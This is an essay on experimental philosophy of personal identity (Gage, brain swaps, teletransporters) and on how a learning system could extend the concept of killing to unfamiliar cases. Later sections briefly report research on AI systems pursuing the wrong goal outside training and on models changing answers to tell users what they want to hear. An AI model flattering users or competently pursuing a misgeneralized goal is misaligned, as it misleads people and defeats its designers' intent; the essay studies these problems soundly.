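|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3 |
| Cannot recognise objects | 2.7 |
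| Has lost the memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| Has lost his desires | 3.7 |
| Has lost his moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of Jim's conscience moved the average past the neutral midpoint. When participants explained their answers, 61% of those who read about the lost conscience said that morality is what gives a person his identity. One participant wrote that without his memories Jim "would have a different character/personality" and would therefore be a different person. This explanation sounds like a judgment about similarity.

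The second study raises the same suspicion. In it, 209 people imagined pills that each remove a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change someone, from 0% ("They're the same person as before") to 100% ("They're completely different now"). The average was 60.7% for moral traits, 51.8% for other personality traits and 39.2% for memories. Forgetting how to ride a bike scored 20.4%, though hardly anyone can think that this makes someone one-fifth a different person. Strohminger and Nichols cite evidence that people believe a person can survive partially, so the percentages could still reflect judgments about identity. But removing psychopathy scored 73.6%, the highest of the moral traits, and it would be natural to say that this pill had cured someone, which assumes that the person who took it still exists.

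In two further studies, people judged which traits would follow a person into a new body. In one, 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved, and they expected it to take his moral traits a little more than his memories (4.73 against 4.21 on a seven-point scale), and both much more than his physical traits (2.19). The ranking was the same whether or not they believed in souls. In the other, 118 people imagined a reincarnation that preserved someone's "true self", and chose which of two traits was more likely to have lasted. They picked honesty in 89% of its pairings and creativity, the most frequently chosen non-moral trait, in 47%. These answers suggest that people consider moral character central to who someone is. They don't show that people think losing it ends the person, because the person survives in both scenarios.

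Herbert, in *Who Are You?*, reports a similar finding from research on dementia, in which moral impairment disrupted perceived identity and amnesia had no measurable effect. Here too, a daughter who says her father is no longer himself may mean that he has changed, while still treating him as her father.

### Changes for the better and for the worse

If the accident had made Gage kinder, his friends might not have said that he was no longer Gage. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia 2015) tested this with 140 participants. Some read that a kind Phineas became cruel, and others that a cruel Phineas became kind. To get them to think about numerical identity, Tobia described a disagreement between two characters. Art thinks that one person went through some changes, while Bart thinks that the original Phineas died and the man after the accident is someone else. Participants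 answered from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart).

The average was 2.61 when Phineas improved and 3.26 when he got worse. Participants were therefore less confident that Phineas had survived a change for the worse, but both averages are on Art's side of the scale, so on average they didn't think he had died.

Tobia's second experiment used Parfit's story about a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals. He arranges to give his land to the peasants, and his wife promises to hold him to this even if he changes his mind. Years later, he does. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land from the peasants and the older man wants to give it to them. Participants again leaned towards Art, but less strongly in the original version (3.63) than in the reversed one (2.85).

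This time, Art and Bart also disagreed about the promise. Art thought the older man could release his wife from it, and Bart thought he couldn't. In the original version, the peasants get the land if Bart is right, and in the reversed version they get it if Art is right. A participant who simply wanted the peasants to have the land would have produced the same pattern, whatever she thought about the nobleman's identity.

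Tobia also mentions an episode of *Star Trek* in which a faulty transporter splits Captain Kirk into a good man and an evil one. The crew call the good one Captain Kirk and the evil one the impostor, although both differ from the original. This suggests that a replica's behaviour could affect whether people accept him as the traveller, though a scriptwriter's choice is weak evidence of what people believe.

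Tobia considers that remarks such as "no longer Gage" could be exaggerations, like "I am not myself today". He leaves open whether the direction of a change matters to identity. If it does, someone has to explain why Gage still seems to be his mother's son after the accident and to owe the same taxes. But he also warns that it begs the question to assume that anyone who thinks Gage is gone must have misunderstood numerical identity.

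Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, extended the objection to many experiments on personal identity, arguing that they fail to distinguish identity from similarity and so don't support some of the conclusions researchers have drawn about common sense. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, explain the argument with two examples. Twins who look exactly alike still need two passports, whereas a man who loses his conscience in an accident doesn't need a new passport and still has to pay his debts.

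De Freitas and his co-authors (2018) replied that the simplest explanation of the findings is that people think moral goodness defines a person: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." If people believe this literally, they should think that Gage's accident left his mother without a son. Later experimenters looked for ways to test whether they do.

### Counting the people in a story

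Some languages have different expressions for the two kinds of sameness. Lithuanian speakers can use *tas pats* for one and the same individual and *toks pats* for someone exactly alike. In a study responding to Nichols and Bruno, Berniūnas and Dranseika explained this contrast to Lithuanian participants. According to Everett and colleagues, participants were then significantly more likely to agree that someone was the same person after losing their memories.

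English has no such pair, so Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues used names, pronouns and a count of people in *One—But Not the Same*. Someone who says that *he* was a gentle boy in Brooklyn and that *he* now enjoys hurting people is talking about one person, however much that person has changed.

Schwenkler and colleagues gave Tobia's story to 301 participants, adding that Phineas grew up in Brooklyn. After choosing between Art and Bart, participants counted the people in the story other than those two and the doctors. They also said whether the man after the accident was born in Brooklyn, and whether he was once kind and then had an accident that made him cruel (or the reverse). The researchers excluded 33 people who counted three or more, but including them didn't affect the results.

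Participants again sided with Art less strongly when Phineas got worse. But 92% counted one person when he got worse and 93% when he improved, and large majorities evidently accepted that the man before and the man after had the same birthplace and history. The spread of the answers implies that at least a few participants leaned towards Bart, who thinks that one person died and another exists now, but then counted only one person. Despite Tobia's explanation, they treated Bart's view as a dramatic way of saying that Phineas had changed.

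The second experiment used Strohminger and Nichols's story about Jim, with 171 participants after exclusions. The original story described a patient who had "lost" his memories or his conscience, which implies that he existed earlier and had them then. Schwenkler and colleagues wrote instead that the patient "has no memories" or "has no moral conscience". On a scale where 1 meant strong agreement that he was still Jim, the averages were 1.93 when he was unchanged, 2.73 without memories and 3.22 without a conscience, though the gap between the last two could be due to chance. The share of participants who counted one person did not fall in the same way. It was 86% when the patient was unchanged, 91% without memories and 93% without a conscience.

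Even when Jim was unchanged, 14% counted two people. Those who counted two in the other versions may therefore have been confused by the story or thought that new brain tissue makes a new person. They may not have thought that Jim ceased to exist because he lost a memory or his conscience.

The body reading predicts these results, because the same living body lasts through both stories. The patient without memories is a problem for the mind reading, but not a decisive one, because he still thinks and acts as Jim did. "No longer Gage" could still be more than exaggeration. Knobe suggests in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* that we have two ways of talking about who someone is, one descriptive and one that expresses values, as when we talk about who a person truly is.

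The method would suit the teletransporter. If the traveller was born in London, someone who thinks the replica is merely like him should deny that the replica was born there, since it was created on Mars. Weaver and Turri's experiments already have part of this advantage because they asked participants which women Derek hugged, and a hug from a man who is only similar to Derek isn't a hug from Derek. Their results are therefore harder to explain by similarity than answers to a question about "the same person" would be.

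### Debts, prison and a job after a brain swap

Another way to find out what people mean by "the same person" is to ask whether the person's duties remain after a change. If a patient is literally a different person after an operation, it seems unfair to make her repay a loan that someone else took out. *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023) begins with a patient who borrowed $10,000 and got a speeding ticket shortly before a head injury. After surgeons replaced the damaged part of the patient's brain, the patient lost their moral conscience in one version and only forgot how to swim in the other.

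Many of the 289 participants were willing to say that losing a conscience had made the patient a different person. Yet 87% of all participants said that the patient still had to repay the loan, and 92% said that the patient had to pay the ticket. What the patient had lost made no detectable difference to either answer. We should expect this if "a different person" usually means someone who has changed a great deal. The result could also mean that participants think debts stay with the body even if it now belongs to a different person.

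To separate these explanations, Protzko and colleagues next used a story in which either of two people might owe the debt. Jane owes $2,000 to her bank, a charity or the tax authorities when she and another driver, Anne, crash. Surgeons put each woman's brain into the other's body. The 300 participants said how much the bank should take from Jane's old account and how much from Anne's. Among the 257 who didn't cancel the obligation, 50% took everything from Jane's account, 21% took everything from Anne's and the rest took something from both.

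Protzko and colleagues conclude that half of these people think the obligation follows the body. But a participant may think that Jane went with her brain, now has Anne's body, and still owns the account she opened before the crash. He would then take the money from Jane's account, and the researchers would count his answer as a belief that the obligation follows the body. The question is also confusing, at least as the paper prints it, because it mistakenly says that Anne's body now has Jane's body in it.

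Protzko and colleagues asked a better question in a much larger study of 1,500 adults, chosen to resemble the US population. Each participant read a story about someone of their own gender. In the version about men, a court has fined John $2,000 and sentenced him to 20 months in prison for cheating on his taxes. He then crashes into Adam, and surgeons swap their brains. To assign the prison sentence, participants chose between "John's body with Adam's brain in it" and "Adam's body with John's brain in it", so they didn't have to work out who owned an account. The researchers also checked that participants knew which patient would remember John's PIN and his spouse's birthday. The results below cover only the 77% who got both questions right. Participants answered all four questions, but the table uses only the one that each person saw first.

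| Question | Entirely the patient with the original brain | Entirely the patient with the original body | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fine? | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| Who goes to prison? | 41% | 11% | 48% |
| Who drives the car? | 25% | 13% | 62% |
| Who sleeps with the spouse? | 26% | 21% | 53% |

No answer won a majority on the fine or the prison sentence. The prison question is probably the best guide to where people think the guilty man is. Anyone can pay a fine, and an estate can pay a dead man's debts, but a court can't send someone to prison in place of a man who has died. Nearly four times as many people said the prison sentence should go with the brain as said it should go with the body.

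The pluralist reading predicts that some duties will carry over differently from others, and the share following the body was indeed 15 points higher for the fine than for prison. If the four questions came first equally often, about 290 people answered each, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The wording is a more likely explanation. In a later study that used the fine again, Protzko and colleagues describe participants dividing it between two accounts, so the fine may still have raised the problem of who owned which account. The spouse question is also complicated, since many people presumably think that the spouse should decide.

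It is unclear why some people divided the prison sentence. Whether John went with his brain or stayed with his body, dividing the sentence makes an innocent man serve part of it. Some may have been unsure which patient was John and spread the risk, like the people who split the traveller's compensation money between the two arrivals from hyperspace. Others may have thought John was partly in each patient.

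A third study, again with 1,500 people, described the operation to some as a swap of brains and to others as a swap of bodies. The wording made no consistent difference, which counts slightly against the sceptical reading. People who believed more strongly that persons have essences (for example, that a heart from a violent criminal could make its recipient more violent) were more likely to leave the fine with the body. People who believed that the mind is distinct from the body were also more likely to do this, though to a smaller extent. Some of them may think that a soul stayed behind when the surgeons moved the brain. They could agree that a person goes where their mind goes, and disagree only about where the mind went.

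In the final study, Protzko and colleagues compared 679 members of the public with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. The professionals were more likely to leave both the fine and a 40-hour employment contract with the body. Asked which recovery room John was in, 40% of the professionals and 32% of the public chose the room with his old body. People who thought a given patient was John also tended to give that patient his duties, with correlations of about 0.45, but many must have placed John in one room and at least some of his duties in the other. Protzko and colleagues suggest that professionals favour the body because it is easier to identify and makes obligations easier to enforce. If so, their answers may reflect which rule they would find workable rather than which patient they think is John.

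### Deciding which patient to help

Everett and colleagues asked what other people owe the patient, not what the patient owes them. Participants named someone close to them, such as a parent, partner or friend. They then imagined that a mad scientist had kidnapped this person and a stranger and swapped their brains. In the first version, the patient with the loved one's brain thinks and acts as the loved one did. In the second, both patients have lost all their memories. In the third, both have lost their moral conscience and show no emotion when the scientist threatens to torture people they used to care about.

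In the first study, 290 participants learned that both patients would die without an injection, and that there was only enough for one. In the second, 288 participants learned that both patients would gradually get worse. Participants could take one home and care for that patient full-time until the patient died, leaving the other in hospital. Before choosing, participants said which patient, if either, was their loved one.

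| Study and version | Patient with the loved one's brain is the loved one | Chose that patient | Chose the patient with the loved one's body | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save: unchanged | 76% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Save: memories lost | 63% | 86% | 8% | 5% |
| Save: conscience lost | 51% | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| Care: unchanged | 65% | 76% | 9% | 16% |
| Care: memories lost | 60% | 61% | 12% | 28% |
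| Care: conscience lost | 59% | 63% | 5% | 32% |

Participants were less likely to give the patients the injection if the patients had lost their conscience, and almost a quarter would have let both die. Losing their memories didn't have this effect. In the second study, more people refused to take either patient home after a loss of memory or conscience. The two losses had about the same effect, but only the increase after the loss of conscience was clearly larger than chance would produce.

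Everett and colleagues reason that if people were judging only similarity, they would call the patient without a conscience different but feel the same duties towards him. Participants in the first study reported weaker duties on several measures, which Everett and colleagues take as a sign that the answers were partly about identity. They also doubt that similarity and identity can be fully separated, because Parfit's psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, seems to involve both.

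But we can owe less to someone because of what they have become. A woman might refuse to nurse a brother who would watch calmly while someone tortured her, without doubting that he is her brother. Protzko and colleagues' first study supports this explanation. Losing a conscience didn't reduce what a patient owed the bank, though it should have if people thought the borrower was gone. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the stories differ in other ways, but it suggests that dislike or fear of the patient could explain much of the effect.

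The second study doesn't help to decide, because the basic effect disappeared. Participants were about equally likely to identify the patient as their loved one whether the patient had lost their conscience or their memory, and ratings of identity didn't differ detectably between any of the versions. Everett and colleagues could not explain why, since the instructions and measures were almost the same as in the first study.

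In each study, only 5% to 10% of people thought that their loved one was the patient with the old body. That is far below the 32% of the public in Protzko and colleagues' study who thought that John was the one with his old body. Everett and colleagues' participants were thinking about someone they loved rather than a stranger who had cheated on his taxes, which may have made the mind, or the brain, seem more important. For both groups, though, the memories either travelled with the brain or disappeared. Neither study shows what people would owe to a replica with a loved one's memories and a new brain.

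### Whether anyone was killed

No participants in these experiments, or in the earlier ones on teletransporters, transplants and uploading, were asked whether anyone had been killed. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence on whether people would call it killing or murder to destroy an original after copying it, or on whether the traveller's consent would change their answer.

Choosing which patient gets an injection is a poor substitute for such a question. In the first of Everett and colleagues' studies, 63% of those who read about memory loss said that the patient with their loved one's brain was their loved one, but 86% chose to save that patient, so at least 23% saved someone they had not identified as their loved one. They may have thought that this patient was the closest thing left to their loved one, or that somebody should get the injection. A participant could likewise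 want to protect a replica while believing that the machine had killed the traveller.

In the same study, when the patients had lost their conscience, 40% of participants said that neither patient was their loved one. The study did not ask them whether the scientist had killed anyone. If they meant their answer literally, their loved one no longer existed, apparently because of the scientist's operation, and they might have agreed that he was a murderer. They might equally have been surprised by that suggestion, because they had only meant that their loved one was no longer the person they knew.

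Participants rated sacrificing the patient with the loved one's brain as less wrong if he had lost his conscience than if he was unchanged. But that patient is clearly alive until somebody withholds the injection. With the teletransporter, we first have to ask whether pressing the button ends anyone's life. Even when everyone agrees that a person died, people can judge the act less wrong and still consider it a killing. Many people who approve of a doctor giving a dying patient a fatal injection at his request would still say that the doctor killed him.

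That example also shows why consent needs its own question. The mad scientist kidnapped his patients, and the surgeons operated on John and Adam while both were in a coma, but Parfit's traveller is healthy and presses the button himself. *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Lewis, Earp and colleagues, 2022) discusses experiments on whether a person's instructions about future medical care remain valid after their brain has deteriorated, though in those cases the patient's body goes on living. Someone might think that the traveller's consent turns a murder into an assisted suicide. Someone else might reply that he agreed only to go to Mars, so if the machine kills him, it does so without his consent.

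The timing of the original's death could matter as much as consent. Someone who thinks the traveller survives an ordinary trip may still call it murder if the scanner leaves him unharmed and an attendant shoots him an hour later, after the replica has woken on Mars.

Asking directly about killing wouldn't remove every ambiguity. The woman whose husband came back cruel might say that the war killed the man she married. Researchers could also ask how many people the story describes and how many of them are dead at the end.

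## What ordinary examples of killing leave undecided for a learning system

None of the participants in these experiments said whether the teletransporter kills people. A system that learned about killing from human judgments would therefore learn mostly from stabbings, operations and road accidents, and would have to extend what it learned to a machine unlike any of its examples. It could do this in more than one way, and the ordinary examples give it no reason to prefer one over another.

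### From examples to a rule

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags any plan that would kill someone. Engineers collect thousands of descriptions of events, and people label each one "killing" or "not killing". The software starts with an arbitrary rule, stored as a long list of numbers, and uses it to estimate the probability that each description is of a killing. A training program compares these probabilities with the labels and changes the numbers slightly so that the probabilities better match the labels. After many rounds, the engineers test the rule on labelled descriptions they had left out of training. If it does well, they use it on new plans.

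Only the examples tell the training program how good a rule is. If f is a rule, x₁ to xₙ are the descriptions and y₁ to yₙ are their labels, a simple measure is the share of mistakes:

error(f) = (number of examples where f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

Two rules that give the same answer on every training example have the same training error, even if they disagree on other cases. Testing the rules on the descriptions the engineers held out probably won't reveal the difference either, because those descriptions come from the same collection as the training examples.

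### Two rules for killing

One possible rule is that an act is a killing if it ends a body's life. Another is that it is a killing if it ends a mind and leaves no successor. A successor is anyone alive afterwards who has the person's memories and character, whether or not that is the same person. Memories and character end only when no brain or record preserves them.

| Case | Body's life ends | Memories and character end | No successor exists | "Ends a body's life" | "Ends a mind without a successor" |
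|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary killing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Killing | Killing |
| Deep anaesthesia | No | No | No | Not killing | Not killing |
| Resuscitation after cardiac arrest | No | No | No | Not killing | Not killing |
| Teletransportation | Yes | No | No | Killing | Not killing |
| Copying, with the original destroyed an hour later | Yes | Only what the last hour added | Unclear | Killing | Unclear |

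A system that had seen only stabbings and harmless events might learn that killing means making someone unconscious, or stopping their heart. Examples of anaesthesia and resuscitation rule out these crude rules, because anaesthetised patients survive being made unconscious and resuscitated patients survive having their hearts stop. But neither example helps to choose between the two rules in the table.

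The three features allow six kinds of case rather than eight, because a successor can't have memories that no longer exist. The ordinary examples in the table cover only two of the six, the one with all three features and the one with none. A rule can label each of the other four kinds "killing" or "not killing", so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the ordinary examples perfectly. Half of them count teletransportation as killing. Adding more examples of the same two kinds, such as more stabbings, wouldn't rule out any of the 16.

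Real records contain some harder cases, such as someone stopping the heart of a patient who is irreversibly unconscious and whose memories have already gone. If people label this a killing, the label counts against the mind rule, because the act ended a body's life but not a mind. The system could then adopt a third rule, that killing means ending a body's life and leaving no successor. This rule classifies the patient's death as a killing but not the traveller's trip to Mars. Nobody has ever had a successor after their body died, so court files and hospital records can't show whether leaving one would stop an act from being a killing.

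In the last case in the table, an attendant shoots the original an hour after the replica wakes up. The mind rule gives no clear answer because the replica has the man's childhood memories but none of his last hour. The attendant hasn't killed anyone if a copy made an hour earlier counts as a successor, but he has if a successor must carry on from the moment of death. Even if everybody labeled this case a killing, an engineer couldn't infer from those labels what they would say about an ordinary trip, where the scan and the destruction happen together.

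### Recognising an ambiguity

AI safety researchers worked on this kind of problem before language models became popular. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell a parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well, and the researchers found that all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them a similar story about his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, because his colleagues had made the slides for different insects on different days.

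A person who noticed that the examples included no Soviet tanks under clouds could ask which difference the army cared about. Taylor and colleagues use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for the task of making a system detect when its examples don't settle a new case, and ask a human only when necessary. *The Value Learning Problem*, by Soares, discusses open problems in learning values from labelled data. Taylor and colleagues credit him with arguing that designers must anticipate cases where a system's past experience is not enough to show what people want.

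One method is "Knows What It Knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh proposed in 2008. The system keeps every rule that still fits its examples. If all the rules agree about a new case, the system gives their answer. If they disagree significantly, it outputs a special symbol, ⊥, and a human provides the correct label, which eliminates some of the rules. A system that kept both rules for killing would classify a stabbing without help and output ⊥ for the teletransporter.

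The method guarantees that the system will ask only a limited number of times and, under certain conditions, make no critical errors. However, efficient versions exist only for simple sets of rules, and the method requires one of those rules to be correct. On the pluralist reading, people use different standards for different purposes, so perhaps no single rule is correct. The method also requires the human to know the right label. If the hospital asked one professional philosopher, the system could permanently discard a rule because of that answer, even though another philosopher would have been almost as likely to give the opposite one.

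Taylor and colleagues consider other methods, which also have trouble with this case. A Bayesian system assigns a probability to each possible rule, so its answer is uncertain when it depends on something the system hasn't learned about. But this works only if the designers included the relevant variable, here whether having a successor matters, and someone building software for a hospital has no obvious reason to think of it. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one, say, 95% of the time, but only if new cases are enough like the old ones. Taylor and colleagues add that 95% is too low when a single error could do great harm.

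### Keeping to clear cases

A system could also avoid unusual cases. Taylor and colleagues imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then telling it to make screwdrivers. If it learns the simplest rule that fits the examples, it might make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheap to make. If it learns the narrowest rule, it will refuse to make any, since it can't exactly reproduce an example. They want a "conservative concept" between these extremes, and suggest that it could consist of the unambiguously positive instances.

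*Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, applies the idea to a system told to produce smiles. A conservative system might still do terrible things, such as giving people heroin, but it would come closer to what its designers wanted than one that covered the world in microscopic smiley faces. The article presents the idea as one possible component of a safer design, not a solution.

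A narrow concept of killing would make the system reckless, because killing is something it should avoid, unlike making screwdrivers, where a narrow concept makes it cautious. Teletransportation is not a typical killing, so a system that avoided only unambiguous killings would press the button. To be cautious, the hospital's software would need a narrow concept of acts that don't kill, and would have to approve only plans that clearly fit it. Such software would stop the teletransporter, but it might also have stopped the first heart transplant, because surgeons had never before removed a patient's heart and expected him to live.

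A commenter on Arbital objected that designers needn't do special work on conservative concepts because there is a strong case for leaving them to the learning algorithm. This seems reasonable for many mistakes. A good algorithm may learn to be careful with unfamiliar drugs if engineers penalise it heavily enough for wrongly calling them safe. But before they can penalise mistakes about the teletransporter, someone must decide whether using it counts as survival or death.

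### Extending the concept

Later researchers studied systems that pursue goals as well as classify cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the first experiments to show a system competently pursuing the wrong goal outside its training. In one, a program learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Throughout training, getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward.

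*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting from incompetence, in which a system fails there because it can no longer work out what to do. Better predictions can fix incompetence, but they may make a system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. A hospital system could predict the position of every atom in the replica and everything he will remember, but those predictions wouldn't determine whether it should count the destruction of the first body as a killing.

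*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the general problem. It calls a training environment ambiguous when two different goals would produce the same behaviour in it but different behaviour elsewhere, and proves that training in such an environment may lead a system to pursue the wrong goal. The paper is mainly about getting a system to answer truthfully when its trainers can't check, but this result applies more widely.

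In the coin game, it is clear which goal is wrong because the programmers wanted the coin. This is unclear for the teletransporter, because both rules about killing fit everything people had in mind when they labelled stabbings and operations. Most of those people had probably never considered a case where the two rules disagree.

Stuart Armstrong calls the task of extending a concept to such cases "concept extrapolation". *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, introduces it with the concept of mass, which a system might have to extend when it learns that the world obeys special relativity. Physicists found that the old concept could become either rest mass or relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The two are practically equal for a cricket ball but very different for a particle moving at almost the speed of light. Both give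 the right predictions if used consistently, so physicists could choose whichever was more convenient. Someone about to step into the scanner may not accept a definition of killing chosen for convenience.

Some methods look for the alternatives automatically. *CoinRun* (2023) describes diversification, which trains a collection of models and then picks one to use. A version called DivDis gives one model several outputs, or "heads". Training rewards each head for matching the labels and penalises dependence between the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled set of examples. If that set included stories about teletransporters, one head might learn the body rule and another the mind rule, and the engineers would discover the ambiguity before anyone built a teletransporter.

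They would need to have thought of including such stories, though. The method would then give them clear alternatives, but they would still have to choose between them.

### What language models answer

Unlike the hospital's software, large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which very probably includes philosophers' arguments about the teletransporter. In January 2025, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test on the forum LessWrong, gave several models the survey's questions and asked how they would answer "if you had opinions on them". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 answered survival, each saying that memories or other psychological traits continue. GPT-4o answered death, saying that the new body is only a replica.

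All four also chose the psychological view of personal identity. Philosophers can consistently hold this view and still answer "death" if they think psychological continuity must have its normal cause, but GPT-4o didn't mention this condition. It tied identity to continuity of consciousness and psychological attributes, "not necessarily to a single, unchanging body", and then treated the new body as a reason to say the traveller had died.

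The test reports only one set of answers from each model, so we can't tell how often GPT-4o would choose survival if asked repeatedly. All of these models are also old now, so the three-to-one tally is very weak evidence of what current models would say.

Other researchers have used the whole survey. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a test by the philosopher David Freeborn, who found that models often agree where philosophers are divided. He warns against calling the answers beliefs, because models often play a role that the prompt suggests and may change their answers under pressure. Philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) had complained that earlier models changed their answers too easily and seemed to tell users what they wanted to hear.

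Shi and Haupt (2026) ran a more systematic test in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*. They gave several models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, profiles of 277 philosophers and asked how each would answer 100 survey questions. The profiles included the philosophers' specialisms and where they took their doctorates. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the variance of the philosophers' real answers to a question averaged 0.062, which was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' 0.026 to 0.043. The models also exaggerated how closely a person's answers to different questions are related, and made specialists in the same field too similar in their answers.

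Part of the lost variety may come from Shi and Haupt's use of a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer every time. If a model gave each of the 277 philosophers a 60% chance of choosing survival, this setting would produce 277 votes for survival, even though those probabilities imply that about 111 philosophers would not choose it. The comparison is also uneven because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, while the models had answered between 36% and 70%.

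Shi and Haupt then trained one of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, on real answers from the 2009 survey. The relations between its answers to different questions became more realistic, but the average variance of the answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028. An engineer who used simulated philosophers to label difficult cases could therefore get near-consensus on a question that divides real philosophers.

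### Repeating a debate and applying a concept

A model that answers "survival, because psychological continuity is preserved" may have applied a rule to the story, or it may have produced the sentence that usually follows such a story in philosophical writing. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared 535 people's answers to a survey on another philosophical debate with the answers of models impersonating them. Even a close match in such a test could come either from applying rules or from repeating familiar views. If models mostly repeat what they have read, their answers about the teletransporter are evidence of what people have written about it, but philosophers and science-fiction fans have probably written far more than anyone else.

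An experimenter could try to separate the two by disguising the case. *Discerning What Matters* shows how to write suitable stories.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) studies moral competence in language models. For its second experiment, researchers wrote 12 new scenarios and removed morally loaded words that might suggest an answer. They also collected responses from professional philosophers and the public for comparison.

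A story could disguise the teletransporter as a clinic that records a patient's body in one city, takes it apart and assembles a matching one in another city from local supplies. The story would avoid the words "teletransporter", "replica" and "survive", and the question would be whether anyone at the clinic had killed somebody. In other versions, the second body would lack the patient's memories, the clinic would wait an hour before taking the first body apart, or nobody would assemble a second one. A model that applies the body rule should answer "killing" every time, while one that applies the mind rule should change its answer when the memories or the second body are missing. If a model's answer changes when only the vocabulary does, it is probably responding to the words.

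Even a consistent pattern wouldn't prove that the model had learned its rule from ordinary killings, because its answer about the clinic might draw on Parfit's similar story. Engineers could train a new model on text with everything about copied people removed. Its answer would show which rule that learning method produces when the examples fit several, but not which rule the people who labelled the examples would have chosen.

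Some evidence suggests that language models are less certain about questions on which people disagree. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three people and a set of language models answered the same questions about the legal philosophy in courts' opinions and dissents. The less the three people agreed, the less certain the models were. If the same were true of killing, engineers could treat a model's uncertainty as a signal to consult a human. But a model may be uncertain about a question because its training data includes arguments about it. It could then be uncertain about teletransportation, which philosophers have discussed for decades, and confident about a new medical procedure that nobody has written about, even though the procedure raises the same problem.

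## Ways to train on judgments that disagree

Suppose the hospital's engineers want to train their software on people's answers about the teletransporter. They decide to label the case with the most common answer, and they look for answers in existing research.

| Whose answers | What they answered | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers in the whole 2020 survey | 40% death, 35% survival, 25% other | "Death" |
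| Philosophers in the comparable leading departments, 2020 | 36% survival, 34% death, 30% neither | "Survival" |
| 50 members of the public who read about Derek's trip to Venus | 86% said that he hugged his wife there | "He travelled" |

The first two rows involve the same machine and differ only in the choice of departments. In the last row the question differs too, because Derek's story never mentions that the machine destroys his body. Engineers who turned "death" into "killing" would make a further assumption.

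The majority label also depends on chance, because many datasets have only three to five labels per example. If the engineers asked five philosophers, chosen at random from those in the whole survey who answered "survival" or "death", the majority would choose "death" about 56% of the time and "survival" about 44%.

### Taking a majority vote

Voting works well when disagreements come from mistakes. If one annotator in five misreads a description of a stabbing, the other four outvote them and the software learns from the right label.

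Careless reading doesn't explain why philosophers disagree about the teletransporter. In the first two rows of the table, the winning label differs from the answers of about 60% and 64% of respondents. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority votes typically favour a Western, White and male perspective. It is unclear which groups a vote on the teletransporter would overrule, and no one could tell from the label alone that anyone had disagreed.

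Votes can also produce labels that contradict each other. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that when different people label different examples, two sentences with the same offensive phrase can get opposite labels. Two identical teletransporters in different cities could get opposite labels for the same reason, and training would then push the software to distinguish them by city.

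The software must either flag a plan or let it through, so it will go against somebody's judgment. This supports voting at some point, but not necessarily before training. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared voting before training with voting after it, using 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. They trained one model on the majority labels and another to predict each annotator's label separately, then took a vote among the second model's predictions. The second model matched the human majority slightly better, scoring 59.5 against 57.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of its flagged posts that are hateful. When they repeated the comparison on six emotions in Reddit posts, voting after training did better for only two emotions, or four after they left out annotators who had labelled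 few posts. Voting after training therefore doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but it keeps the individual answers with little downside.

A model that matches the majority's judgments about killing may still do so for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the reasons that people and language models gave for their judgments about everyday morality, duties and justice. The strongest models usually chose the majority label, but their reasons differed systematically from people's.

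### Keeping the label distribution

The engineers could instead train the software on the shares of people who gave each answer. A common way to do this uses log loss, which penalises a model by −ln q when it gave probability q to the answer that a particular annotator chose. If 40% of annotators answer "death", 35% "survival" and 25% something else, the average loss is:

L = −(0.40 ln q₁ + 0.35 ln q₂ + 0.25 ln q₃)

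Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the model's probabilities for the three answers, and they must add up to 1. Moving a tiny amount of probability ε from "survival" to "death" lowers the loss by about 0.40ε/q₁ and raises it by about 0.35ε/q₂. At the minimum, no such move helps, so:

0.40/q₁ = 0.35/q₂ = 0.25/q₃

The three probabilities and the three shares each add up to 1, so each ratio must equal 1. The model therefore does best by giving "death" 40%, "survival" 35% and the other answers 25%.

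| Model's probabilities (death, survival, other) | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 1.081 |
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1.099 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 1.164 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 1.840 |

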